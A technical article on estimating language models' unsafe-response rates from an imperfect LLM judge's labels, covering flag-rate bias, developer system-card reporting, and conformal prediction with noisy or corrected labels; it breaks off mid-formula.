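# Reporting the rate of unsafe responses when the grader is an imperfect LLM judge: conformal and confidence bounds

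## The unsafe rate, the judge and the conformal guarantee

A safety evaluation estimates how often a language model gives responses it should not give. The evaluator collects prompts (such as requests for help making a weapon, or messages from someone at risk of self-harm), runs the model on each one, and labels every response safe or unsafe. The result is usually one percentage, which developers publish when they release a model and people use to compare models.

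The labels depend on human judgement, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a response is unsafe if it declines to name a drug dose and then explains how to inject more safely. To get a well-defined number, an evaluator therefore fixes a reference labelling, which consists of particular annotators, a written policy, and a rule for settling disagreements. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that would be labelled unsafe under the reference labelling, and the pass rate is one minus the unsafe rate.

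The definition says "would call" because humans rarely label every response. An evaluation can include tens of thousands of responses in several languages, so the usual labeller is a judge, which is a language model or classifier that marks each response safe or unsafe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as a cheap and scalable substitute for human evaluation, and it treats the human verdict as the truth. The share of responses that the judge marks unsafe is the flag rate. People want to know the unsafe rate, but an evaluation with a judge measures the flag rate, so they need a way to estimate the unsafe rate from it, with a range they can trust.

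Two areas of statistics are relevant to this problem. One grew out of medical screening, where epidemiologists had to estimate how common a disease was from a test that made mistakes. The other is conformal prediction, which provides a guarantee for predictions about individual cases. Researchers have extended it to data with wrong labels.

### How judge errors move the flag rate

Two probabilities describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a truly unsafe response. The false-flag rate (one minus specificity in medical testing) is the probability that it flags a truly safe one. "Truly" means according to the reference labelling.

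Every flag falls either on an unsafe response that the judge caught or on a safe response that the judge got wrong. Adding the two kinds gives

flag rate = sensitivity × unsafe rate + false-flag rate × (1 − unsafe rate).

Lee and colleagues derive the same relation for evaluations that count correct answers. Their "sensitivity" is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, so anyone applying their formulas to safety has to swap the two error rates.

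An invented example shows the size of the effect. A judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-flag rate of 0.03, which makes it a fairly good judge. It grades 2,000 responses from a model whose unsafe rate is 3%. On average the counts come out like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe by the reference labelling | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Safe by the reference labelling | 58 | 1,882 | 1,940 |
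| Total | 112 | 1,888 | 2,000 |

The judge flags 112 of 2,000 responses, or 5.6%, nearly double the 60 that are unsafe. More than half of the flagged responses are safe. The judge wrongly flags only 3% of safe responses, but there are 1,940 of them.

Suppose the evaluator adds the usual 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture a fixed unknown quantity in a stated share of repetitions. For a proportion *p* from *n* responses, the standard formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives 4.6% to 6.6%, well above the true unsafe rate of 3%. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise with fresh responses, the interval would contain 3% in well under one repetition in a thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval estimates the flag rate rather than the unsafe rate.

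More data makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate. With 200,000 responses and the same flag rate, the interval shrinks to about 5.5% to 5.7%, but the estimate is still wrong by the same amount.

The direction of the bias depends on the unsafe rate itself. False flags push the flag rate up and missed unsafe responses push it down, so the two cancel when

false-flag rate × (1 − unsafe rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × unsafe rate.

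The share of responses the judge flags equals the true unsafe rate when that rate is false-flag rate ÷ (false-flag rate + 1 − sensitivity). For the invented judge, this is 0.03 ÷ 0.13, or about 23%. The judge overstates unsafe rates below 23% and understates those above it. On a set of jailbreak prompts where 40% of responses are unsafe, it would flag about 38%. Lee and colleagues give an example with a less accurate judge, which accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher.

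On ordinary prompts, safety-trained models mostly have unsafe rates far below this crossover, so the false-flag rate dominates. With the invented judge, a model that never gave an unsafe response would still have a flag rate of 3%. False flags also make differences between models look smaller. Cutting the unsafe rate from 3% to 1% is a threefold improvement, but it only lowers the flag rate from 5.6% to 3.9%.

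That calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models. If one model writes long, cautious, detailed answers and the judge tends to flag detail, the models can have different flag rates even when their unsafe rates are equal. Lee and colleagues make this point about reported progress in general, noting that some apparent gains may come from the evaluation procedure.

### What developers report

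Developers publish safety results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports a "harmless response rate" for single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 scores 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the instructions it receives on the consumer site. In this report's terms, those are flag rates of 5.33% and 0.47%.

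The ± gives an interval of a sort, but in the section on harmful requests Anthropic does not define it, name the grader or give the grader's error rate. For most of the method, Anthropic refers readers to the card for Claude Opus 5. That card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from July, has the same kind of table and in turn refers readers to the card for Claude Sonnet 5.

The small margins suggest that they reflect sampling alone. Opus 5 scores 96.34% (± 0.16%). If the grader's false-flag rate were 0.5%, humans would have to label about 7,500 safe responses to estimate that rate to within 0.16 percentage points, and more if the rate were higher. An audit this large (a set of responses that both humans and the judge label, to measure the judge's errors) is possible, but the developer would probably report it next to the result.

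A grader with the invented judge's error rates would produce Fable 5.1's 5.33% from an unsafe rate of about 2.7%. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's grader is that error-prone, and the result on the consumer site is evidence against it. The grader flags only 0.47% of responses there, so its false-flag rate on those responses cannot be much above half a percent. The rate could differ on the responses without a system prompt, because those are different responses. Anthropic calls the grading "deliberately conservative" and reports that many of the flagged answers on illegal substances actively discouraged use, while still containing procedural detail. Whether those flags are errors depends on the reference labelling. They are correct under a policy that forbids the detail, but some may be false flags under the card's definition of the metric, which is whether the response helped with the requested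 harm. In that case, part of the 1.7-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would be a difference in false flags.

Strict grading makes sense for finding failure modes, but it is worse for estimating a rate unless someone also measures how strict it is.

The two cards show another source of error that the margins leave out. In July, the older model Claude Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) on the consumer site. In September, it was 99.54% (± 0.07%). The flag rate had dropped by about two thirds, and the change was about seven times the margin stated in July. Anthropic attributes differences of this kind to "routine evaluation updates", which may have changed the prompts, the grader or something else. A reader who took ± 0.14% as the whole uncertainty about Fable 5 would have greatly underestimated it.

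OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the main set of prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It mentions no intervals in the text on the main set, and gives no error rate for the grader in either part. OpenAI says that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and sensibly advises against comparing scores directly with those from earlier cards. This implies that the score depends on the grader as well as on the model.

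Lee and colleagues observe that evaluations with LLM judges typically report the raw share without an interval. The Anthropic and OpenAI reports are careful by that standard, but where they give a margin, a reader still cannot tell how far the judge's mistakes might have shifted the estimate.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a new response a conformal set, which is a set of possible labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability. With two labels, the set can be {safe}, {unsafe}, {safe, unsafe} or empty.

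*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of *n* cases with known labels. The method is called "split" because it keeps the calibration cases separate from the classifier's training data.

The evaluator chooses a score, a function of a case and a candidate label that is large when the label fits the classifier's output poorly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. The evaluator computes the score of each calibration case with its true label, sorts the *n* scores in increasing order, and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. This threshold is called the calibration quantile, and α is the error rate that the evaluator will tolerate. The conformal set for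 a new response contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

For example, suppose that a classifier gives each response a probability of being unsafe, that humans have labelled nine calibration cases, and that the evaluator wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2.

| Classifier's probability of "unsafe" | Human label | Score of the human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | safe | 0.02 |
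| 0.04 | safe | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | safe | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | safe | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | safe | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | safe | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | safe | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | unsafe | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | unsafe | 0.80 |

The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60. The label set for a new response includes "safe" if the response's probability of being unsafe is at most 0.60, and "unsafe" if that probability is at least 0.40. A response at 0.10 gets {safe}, a response at 0.90 gets {unsafe}, and a response at 0.50 gets both labels, which indicates uncertainty.

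The guarantee is

P(the set for a new case contains its true label) ≥ 1 − α.

To see why, suppose we rank the new case's score, computed with its true label, together with the nine calibration scores. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). It is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10, which is exactly when it is at or below the threshold. The coverage holds even for a bad classifier, which produces high scores on the calibration cases and therefore a high threshold and large sets.

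The conformal guarantee depends instead on the calibration cases and new cases being exchangeable. Einbinder and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution, which satisfy this condition. It generally fails when the calibration cases come from last year's prompts and the new cases come from this year's attackers.

The probability in the guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. An evaluator who draws nine easy calibration cases gets a low threshold, and may then cover well under 80% of later cases. The guarantee applies to the average coverage over such draws, and with larger calibration sets the coverage from individual draws is closer to that average.

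### Coverage on the unsafe responses

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage, meaning that it holds on average over safe and unsafe cases together. That average can hide poor coverage of the unsafe cases, which matter most in safety work. In the table of nine, the threshold of 0.60 covers all seven safe cases but only one of the two unsafe ones.

The invented judge gives a larger example of the same thing. It outputs only a verdict, so a label's score is defined as 0 if it matches the verdict and 1 otherwise. The judge agrees with the reference labelling on 96.8% of responses, so with a large human-labelled calibration set and a target of 95%, the threshold is 0 and each conformal set contains only the judge's verdict. Marginal coverage is therefore 96.8%, but coverage among the unsafe responses is 90%, which is the judge's sensitivity. A rule that always answered {safe} would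 have higher marginal coverage, 97%, but would cover none of the unsafe responses.

Label-conditional coverage is a stronger requirement that rules this out. The set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α among the truly unsafe responses, and also among the truly safe ones. An evaluator can achieve this by calibrating each label separately, so the threshold for "unsafe" comes only from calibration cases that humans called unsafe.

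The recipe requires a lot of labeling when unsafe responses are rare. For 95% coverage it needs at least 19 unsafe calibration cases before it can set a threshold that excludes anything, and at an unsafe rate of 3% an evaluator would have to label about 630 random responses to find them. The sets can also be mostly uninformative. The invented judge misses 10% of unsafe responses, which is more than the 5% allowed, so the threshold for "unsafe" rises to 1 and every set includes "unsafe". All the responses that the judge passed, about 94% of the total, get {safe, unsafe}. These sets correctly reflect what a yes-or-no judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 can establish about a single response at that level of confidence. A judge that gave graded probabilities could do better, because the evaluator could separate near misses from clear passes.

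Even with label-conditional coverage, a set for one response is not yet a bound on the rate of unsafe responses.

### Four positions on the judge's labels

So far, the conformal recipe has used human labels for calibration. The evaluator in the running example has 2,000 judge labels and perhaps a few hundred human labels, and researchers disagree about how to use the two sets.

Einbinder and colleagues argue that calibrating on uncorrected noisy labels usually works, because label noise tends to spread out the scores and make the prediction sets larger than necessary. Other conformal methods adjust the threshold, using a model of how often the noisy labels are wrong for each true label. Lee and colleagues work directly on the rate. They estimate the judge's error rates from an audit, solve the flag-rate equation for the true rate, and put an ordinary confidence interval around the result.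 Prediction-powered inference, which they treat as a rival method, bases its estimate on the human labels and uses the judge's labels to make it more precise.

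## Calibrating on judge labels without correction

The simplest option is to calibrate on the judge's labels as if they were correct. The conformal set for a new response is then guaranteed to contain the judge's verdict with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is of little use by itself, because the evaluator could run the judge on the new response. The evaluator needs the set to contain the human label as well. Einbinder and colleagues argued in 2022 that it usually does, and that correcting for label noise is unnecessary outside pathological cases.

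### Why random errors enlarge the sets

Changing a few correct labels at random raises the conformal scores, because most of the original labels fit the classifier's output well and most of the replacements fit badly. The calibration quantile rises too, and this higher threshold lets more labels into each prediction set.

The general form of this argument comes from Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, a revision of the same paper. Write *s* for the score of a new case with its true label and *s̃* for its score with the noisy label. Assume that noisy scores tend to be at least as high as clean ones, so that for every threshold *t*

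P(*s̃* ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*s* ≤ *t*).

If *q* is the threshold from the noisy calibration labels, then

P(*s* ≤ *q*) ≥ P(*s̃* ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α.

The left inequality is the assumption at *t* = *q*, and the right one is the ordinary guarantee for noisy labels. Since *s* ≤ *q* means that the set contains the true label, the set covers the truth at least as often as promised. Nobody can check the assumption without true labels, so most of the theory is about finding kinds of noise that satisfy it.

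The simplest kind of label noise is the uniform flip. With *K* possible labels, the labeller keeps the true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one uniformly from all *K*, including the true one. With two labels, ε = 0.10 means 5% of labels are wrong. A label with true probability *p* has probability (1 − ε)*p* + ε/*K* under the noisy labelling, so the flips pull every probability towards 1/*K*.

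Einbinder and colleagues prove that the sets still cover the true label under this model for two common scores. Proposition 1 covers adaptive prediction sets (APS), where a label's score is the total probability of that label and every label the classifier ranks above it. The classifier must rank the labels in order of their probabilities under the noisy labelling, but the probabilities it outputs can be wrong. Proposition 2 covers the score used in the nine-case example above, one minus the classifier's probability. Here the classifier must output the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and ε can be at most (1 − 1/*K*)². For two labels the limit is 0.25, or 12.5% wrong labels. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, drops the exact-probability requirement and the limit on ε, so a correct ranking is enough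 for either score.

Even the ranking condition matters less than it seems to. Under uniform flips, any method of building sets satisfies

coverage of the noisy label = (1 − ε) × coverage of the true label + ε × (average set size ÷ *K*),

because a uniformly drawn label lands in the set with probability (set size ÷ *K*). Noisy coverage is thus a weighted average of two numbers. If it is 90% and the true coverage is lower, then average set size ÷ *K* must be above 90%. With two labels, the average set would have to contain more than 1.8 of them. An evaluator would notice that, since most responses would get {safe, unsafe}.

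### Experiments with noisy labels

Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of real labelling errors on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images in ten categories, each labelled by about 50 people. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated for 90% coverage on 2,000 labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images. Coverage on the other 8,000 images was about 93%, compared with 90% when they calibrated on majority labels. The sets also grew, as the theory predicts. For example, one picture of a cat got {cat, dog} instead of {cat}.

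This is good evidence that human labelling errors do little harm when categories are equally common, as the ten in CIFAR-10 are. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when a labeller tends to mistake a rare category for a common one.

The paper does simulate that situation, using 60,000 generated examples in ten classes. The simulation used 50,000 of them to train classifiers and split the rest equally between calibration and testing. It corrupted 5% of the training and calibration labels in several ways, again with a 90% target.

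| Corruption of 5% of labels | Coverage of the true label |
| --- | --- |
| Change to a different label, uniformly at random | About 94% |
| Follow the confusions of an ideal classifier | Above 90%, similar to uniform flips |
| Relabel the rarest class as the commonest | Lower than with clean labels |
| Swap the most often confused pair of classes | About 89% |
| Relabel the classifier's mistakes as its own best guess | About 85% to 87%, depending on the score |
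| Change whichever labels lower the threshold most | About 85% |

The 94% follows from the formula above. Replacing 5% of labels with a different label corresponds to ε of about 0.056. If the average set contains one or two of the ten labels, 90% noisy coverage then implies 94% to 95% true coverage. The 85% in the last row is the lowest coverage possible with that much noise.

Relabelling a rare class as the most common one lowers coverage because it reduces the scores used for calibration. A classifier usually gives a rare label a low probability, so the true label has a high score. The common label that replaces it has a lower score, so the threshold falls. Einbinder and colleagues call this kind of error "not uncommon" in medicine, where annotators are likely to mark a few abnormal cases as normal.

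Some judges give a harm score, say from 1 to 10, rather than a yes or no, and the pattern for numerical labels like these is similar. Symmetric noise made the prediction intervals too wide, which is safe, but noise that pulled labels towards their mean made them too narrow. When the noise pushed every label upwards and the model was trained on the same noisy labels, the intervals also shifted upwards and missed the true values too often. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale could therefore make the intervals too narrow, and one that rates everything too harshly could make them too high.

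Einbinder and colleagues later extended the argument to the false-negative rate, the average share of an image's true labels that are missing from its set. Nine people labelled 117 photographs, missing 1.25 objects per image on average and wrongly adding 0.5. After calibration on 105 of these, the false-negative rate stayed within the target on 40,000 cleanly labelled images. It also did so on a dataset where 40% of the original labels were wrong. The extension looks useful for a judge that checks each response against a list of policies, but the false-negative rate divides by the number of true labels, so it is undefined for most responses, which violate no policy.

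### Noise that breaks the guarantee

No version of the result holds for all noise. Proposition 5 in the 2022 paper shows that for any noise that changes the overall distribution of labels, some score function gives lower coverage than it would with clean calibration. The proof uses a function that scores 0 for labels that are more common under the noisy labelling than in truth, and 1 for all others. The noisy calibration set then contains too many zeros, which makes a low threshold more likely. Coverage falls below 1 − α only if the noise is large enough.

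This score function is quite ordinary in safety grading, although the paper describes it as adversarially chosen. When a lenient judge labels too many responses "safe", the bad score is 0 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe" on every response. A classifier produces these scores if it always gives "unsafe" a probability of zero, and training on data that is 97% safe can easily lead to something close to that.

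Suppose the lenient judge has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a false-flag rate of 0.1%. Among 2,000 responses, 60 of which are unsafe, it flags about 32 and labels the other 1,968 safe. For a 98% target, the threshold is the 1,961st smallest score, which is 0, so every response gets {safe}. The true coverage is 97%, below the target. With human labels, only 1,940 scores would be 0, so the threshold would be 1 and every response would get {safe, unsafe}. Those sets are uninformative, but they always contain the true label.

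An evaluator who knows how large the noise is can lower α to compensate. Einbinder and colleagues measure the noise by the total variation distance *d*, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Split conformal prediction run at level α′ produces sets that cover the noisy label with probability at least 1 − α′. Replacing the noisy label with the true one changes that probability by at most *d*, so setting α′ = α − *d* restores the guarantee that the sets cover the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

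The published formulas instead add the noise term to α, which would make the sets smaller. This must be a slip, because the authors derive the formula from a bound on lost coverage in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). The 2024 version also doubles the term, apparently because of a lemma in the 2022 paper about swapping two independent cases.

For the hypothetical judge, *d* is at most the share of wrong labels, which is 64 out of 2,000, or 3.2%. A 95% target then requires calibrating at 98.2%. With the doubled term, α′ would be negative, and the only valid sets would contain both labels.

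Einbinder and colleagues doubt that the correction is very useful. The distance is hard to estimate without clean labels, and even slight Gaussian noise brings it close to its maximum of 1 if the true values have a narrow enough spread. Slight noise is less of a problem with a yes-or-no judge, because the error rate limits the distance, but measuring the error rate still takes human labels.

*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) describes a gentler correction, also due to Barber and colleagues. It assumes that a share 1 − δ of the calibration data comes from the correct distribution and the rest from anywhere, and it replaces α with α′ = α(1 − δ). If the invented judge's errors depend only on the true label, every kind of correctly labelled case keeps at least 90% of its proper frequency, so δ = 0.10 and a 95% target requires calibrating at 95.5%. On the same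 assumption, an evaluator who makes no correction still gets at least 94.4% coverage, which is a strong argument for leaving the labels alone. This argument no longer holds if the judge always misses some kind of unsafe response, because then no δ below 1 works.

### Applying the argument to a safety judge

A judge's misses change the rare label, unsafe, to the common one, safe, as in the failing simulation. Its false flags do the reverse. The invented judge makes 58 false flags and only 6 misses, so its errors mostly spread the labels more evenly between safe and unsafe.

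Whether this helps for a group of responses with the same classifier output depends on *p*, the share of the group that is truly unsafe. If the judge's error rates are the same in every group, it flags a share 0.03 + 0.87*p*, which is larger than *p* when *p* is below 23%, the same crossover as for the flag rate. In those groups, the set {safe} contains the human label more often than the judge's label. In groups between 23% and 50% unsafe, it contains the human label less often, so the protection fails on borderline responses. But most responses are clearly safe, and they dominate the average. If every response got {safe}, the sets would cover 94.4% of the judge's labels and 97% of the human labels.

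Einbinder and colleagues are right about marginal coverage for this judge, but the gain in coverage comes from the safe responses. An evaluator could try to cover the unsafe ones by calibrating the "unsafe" threshold separately, on the 112 responses the judge flagged. The 58 false flags among them would probably raise that threshold, which would help cover unsafe responses. But the calibration set would not include the 6 unsafe responses the judge missed, and if the classifier also rates those as safe, the threshold could still be too low to cover them. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can raise or lower this label-conditional coverage, by an amount that depends on the distribution of the scores.

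A worse problem arises when the classifier and the judge make the same mistakes. The simulation that relabelled the classifier's errors with its own best guess came close to this, and it lowered coverage by three to five points. In the extreme case, one model supplies both the scores and the labels. If the invented judge does this with yes-or-no verdicts, every calibration score is 0, so the sets repeat its verdicts and cover 96.8% of human labels whatever the target is. With a 99% target, coverage falls more than two points short of the guarantee, even though the calibration data show no errors.

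The 2022 abstract claims that uncorrected calibration works "unless the noise distribution is adversarially designed", but the 2024 abstract narrows this to noise that is "dispersive and increases variability". The 2024 text still recommends the unmodified method for most practical settings. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026), by three of the same authors, starts from the premise that corruption breaks the usual assumption and develops a method to account for it. Evaluators using a safety judge should rely on the narrower claim, which requires them to show that the judge's errors are of the harmless, dispersive kind.

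### The flag rate stays wrong

Judge errors can bias the estimated unsafe rate even when they don't harm conformal coverage. The best case for uncorrected calibration is a judge whose errors are random and equally common in both classes. If such a judge gets 3% of labels wrong and the true unsafe rate is also 3%, it flags 0.97 × 3% + 0.03 × 97%, or 5.8%, of responses as unsafe. The errors pull every probability towards one half, which makes the conformal sets conservative but also nearly doubles the estimated unsafe rate.

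An evaluator could instead estimate a range for the unsafe rate from the sets. On average, the rate is at most the share of sets that include "unsafe" plus the share that miss the true label. It is at least the share of {unsafe} sets minus the share that miss. With 95% coverage, up to 5% of sets can miss, which is more than the 3% of responses that are unsafe. Sets that contain both labels widen the range further. If 4% of responses get {unsafe} and another 10% get {safe, unsafe}, the unsafe rate could be from 0% to 19%, and calibrating on more judge labels would not narrow that range.

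## Correcting the conformal threshold for judge errors

An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for its errors. In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Matteo Sesia, Y. X. Rachel Wang and Xin Tong derive the change in coverage that noisy labels cause, estimate it from those labels, and shift the threshold to cancel it. The method aims at label-conditional coverage, so its guarantee applies to the unsafe responses in particular. But it needs a very large number of labels when unsafe responses are rare. With the 112 flagged responses in the running example, it puts "unsafe" in almost every set.

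### The coverage inflation factor

Suppose the evaluator calibrates the threshold for "unsafe" on the flagged responses alone, using scores from a separate classifier.

Write F(*t* | unsafe) for the share of truly unsafe responses whose "unsafe" score is at most *t*, and define F(*t* | safe), F(*t* | flagged) and F(*t* | passed) in the same way. The evaluator wants F(*t* | unsafe), the coverage of the unsafe responses at threshold *t*, to be at least 1 − α. Calibration on judge labels controls F(*t* | flagged) instead. Sesia and colleagues call the difference the coverage inflation factor:

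Δ(*t*) = F(*t* | unsafe) − F(*t* | flagged).

Their Theorem 1 says that if *t̂* is the uncorrected threshold from *n* flagged responses, then

1 − α + E[Δ(*t̂*)] ≤ coverage of unsafe responses ≤ 1 − α + E[Δ(*t̂*)] + 1/(*n* + 1).

The upper bound also requires the scores to be distinct. With 112 flagged responses, the two bounds differ by less than one percentage point, so Δ accounts for nearly all of the gap between the target and the actual coverage. The theorem holds for any kind of label noise.

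To say more about Δ, Sesia and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, where the chance of a judge error depends only on the true label. (LLM judges may well violate this.) The flagged responses are then a mixture of typical unsafe responses and typical safe ones. For the invented judge the proportions are 48% and 52%, so

F(*t* | flagged) = 0.48 × F(*t* | unsafe) + 0.52 × F(*t* | safe),

and therefore

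Δ(*t*) = 0.52 × [F(*t* | unsafe) − F(*t* | safe)].

The factor is positive whenever a threshold includes "unsafe" in the sets for unsafe responses more often than in those for safe responses. This is the two-label case of Corollary 1, under which uncorrected sets are conservative if the difference in brackets is never negative. Any classifier with some ability to distinguish safe from unsafe responses should satisfy this condition, at least roughly. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), which uses the same factor for marginal coverage, points to a weaker condition, that the factor only has to be non-negative at the threshold that calibration selects.

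The assumption of class-conditional noise also implies that the 6 unsafe responses the judge missed resemble the 54 it caught, so leaving them out of the calibration does no harm.

The uncorrected sets are very conservative here, though. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 102nd smallest of the 112 flagged scores. Only 54 of the flagged responses are unsafe, so at least 48 of the 58 false flags must also fall at or below the threshold. If false flags are scored like other safe responses, about four in five of all safe responses get "unsafe" in their sets, and the sets cover almost every unsafe response only because they rarely exclude that label.

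### Estimating the factor from the judge's labels

The mixture proportions form a matrix M, which gives the probability of each true label given the judge's label. For the invented judge it is:

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| Judge passes | 0.003 | 0.997 |

M turns the score distributions of unsafe and safe responses into those of flagged and passed responses. Its inverse, V, goes the other way. If the "truly unsafe" column of M contains *a* for flagged responses and *b* for passed ones, the "unsafe" row of V is

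(1 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*) and −(1 − *a*)/(*a* − *b*),

or about 2.08 and −1.08. In other words,

F(*t* | unsafe) = 2.08 × F(*t* | flagged) − 1.08 × F(*t* | passed).

The flagged group is about half safe responses, and the passed group is almost entirely safe, so subtracting some of the second from the first leaves the unsafe part. The inflation factor becomes

Δ(*t*) = 1.08 × [F(*t* | flagged) − F(*t* | passed)].

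Once the evaluator has V, they can estimate this without further human labels. Suppose that at some threshold, 53 of the 112 flagged responses (47%) and 94 of the 1,888 passed ones (5%) score low enough for their sets to include "unsafe". The estimated factor is then about 0.46, and the estimated coverage of unsafe responses is 93%. Uncorrected calibration would reject this threshold because it covers only 47% of the flagged responses. Yet the threshold seems to cover enough of the unsafe responses, and it adds "unsafe" to the sets of only about 5% of the safe ones. The correction could therefore bring a large gain.

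The corrected threshold is the smallest flagged score *t* for which

estimated F(*t* | flagged) + estimated Δ(*t*) ≥ 1 − α + δ.

The left side is the estimated coverage of unsafe responses, and δ is a margin for sampling error. If no score satisfies the inequality, the evaluator sets the threshold to its maximum, so every set includes "unsafe". The evaluator repeats the procedure for "safe", using the other row of V.

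Theorem 2 guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for each true label if the draws are independent and come from one distribution, the noise is class-conditional, and M is known and invertible. The classifier does not have to be accurate, so the evaluator no longer needs the condition in Corollary 1. Theorem 3 shows that, under some regularity conditions, coverage approaches 1 − α as the calibration set grows, so the prediction sets do not stay needlessly large.

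### How many flagged responses the correction needs

For two labels, with *n* flagged responses and more passed ones than flagged, the margin for the "unsafe" threshold is

δ = *c*(*n*) + (2 × |*v*| / √*n*) × [1/√*n* + √((ln 4 + ln *n*)/2)],

where *v* is the off-diagonal entry of V, here −1.08. The first term, *c*(*n*), is the average of the largest amount by which the empirical distribution of *n* uniform draws exceeds the true one. It is about 0.63/√*n*. (The published formula also caps the bracket at about 2.5, which matters only above roughly 70,000 flagged responses.)

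With 112 flagged responses, *c*(*n*) is 0.06 and the rest of δ is 0.38, so δ is about 0.44. For a 90% target, the estimated coverage would have to reach 134%. True coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the estimate would have to be too high by more than three standard errors. So in practice every set includes "unsafe", and the evaluator cannot clear any response as safe. The correction changes the "safe" threshold little, because only 0.3% of passed responses are unsafe and the margin is under 0.02.

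The margin falls to 0.10 at about 2,900 flagged responses, and this judge would have to grade about 51,000 to flag that many. Excluding "unsafe" only starts to become realistic at that point, because the estimated coverage still has to reach 100%. Lowering the required estimated coverage to 95% takes about 13,000 flagged responses out of 230,000 graded.

These numbers depend heavily on how many of the flags are false. The table gives the sample at which δ reaches 0.10 for a judge with sensitivity 0.90.

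| Unsafe rate | False-flag rate | Off-diagonal entry of V | Flagged responses needed | Total responses needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3% | −1.08 | 2,900 | 51,000 |
| 1% | 3% | −3.31 | 28,000 | 720,000 |
| 3% | 0.5% | −0.18 | 170 | 5,200 |

The correction requires many more responses when the model is safer. Cutting the unsafe rate from 3% to 1% multiplies the required sample by 14, because more than three quarters of the flags are then false. A judge with higher specificity reduces the required sample just as sharply, so an evaluator using this method should probably work on the false-flag rate before collecting more responses.

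Judge labels are cheap enough that some developers could grade 51,000 responses, but the proof requires independent draws. Grading the same 2,000 responses repeatedly therefore does not help, and sampling 25 answers to each of 2,000 prompts helps less, if at all, than drawing the same number of responses independently.

The evaluator could also skip the correction and calibrate on human labels directly. For 90% coverage, this takes only nine unsafe cases, which means labeling about 300 random responses. The threshold would be crude, because it would be the highest of nine scores, but the guarantee would hold without any assumption about the judge. Sesia and colleagues anticipate this alternative and argue that clean labels are often too scarce to set a separate threshold for every class, while a simple noise model has few parameters to estimate. That argument is good when there are many classes,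 but much weaker for a single yes-or-no question about safety, where the evaluator has to set only two thresholds and needs to find some unsafe responses anyway to measure the judge's sensitivity.

### Evidence from tests with known noise

The method works well in Sesia and colleagues' simulations, but under much easier conditions. Their main two-class experiments use 10,000 calibration cases, equally common classes, and uniform noise that makes 10% of the labels wrong. The off-diagonal entry of V is then only −0.125 and each class has about 5,000 cases, which puts δ below 0.02. The corrected sets reached their target coverage and were smaller than the uncorrected ones.

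*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) includes a separate test on a Californian census-survey task with artificial label noise. Compared with ordinary label-conditional calibration, Sesia and colleagues' method raised the coverage of the worst-covered class at all three noise levels and reduced the average set size at the two higher ones. The paper also tests Clarkson and colleagues' correction for marginal coverage. At a noise level of 0.2, this correction lowered coverage from 93.1% to 90.7%, close to the apparent 90% target, and the average set size from 1.54 labels to 1.47. Both methods had access to the true noise mechanism, which an evaluator using an LLM judge does not have.

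### When the error rates are uncertain

Theorem 4 covers the more realistic case where the evaluator has only a confidence region for the off-diagonal entries of V. The region must contain the true entries with probability 1 − α_V and must come from data independent of the calibration set, such as a separate human audit.

With two labels, the region for the "unsafe" row is a single interval for *v*. Suppose the audit gives −1.3 to −0.9, an interval of width 0.4. As long as flagged responses tend to have lower "unsafe" scores than passed ones, the published formula reduces to

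estimated Δ(*t*) = (0.9 − 0.4) × [F(*t* | flagged) − F(*t* | passed)].

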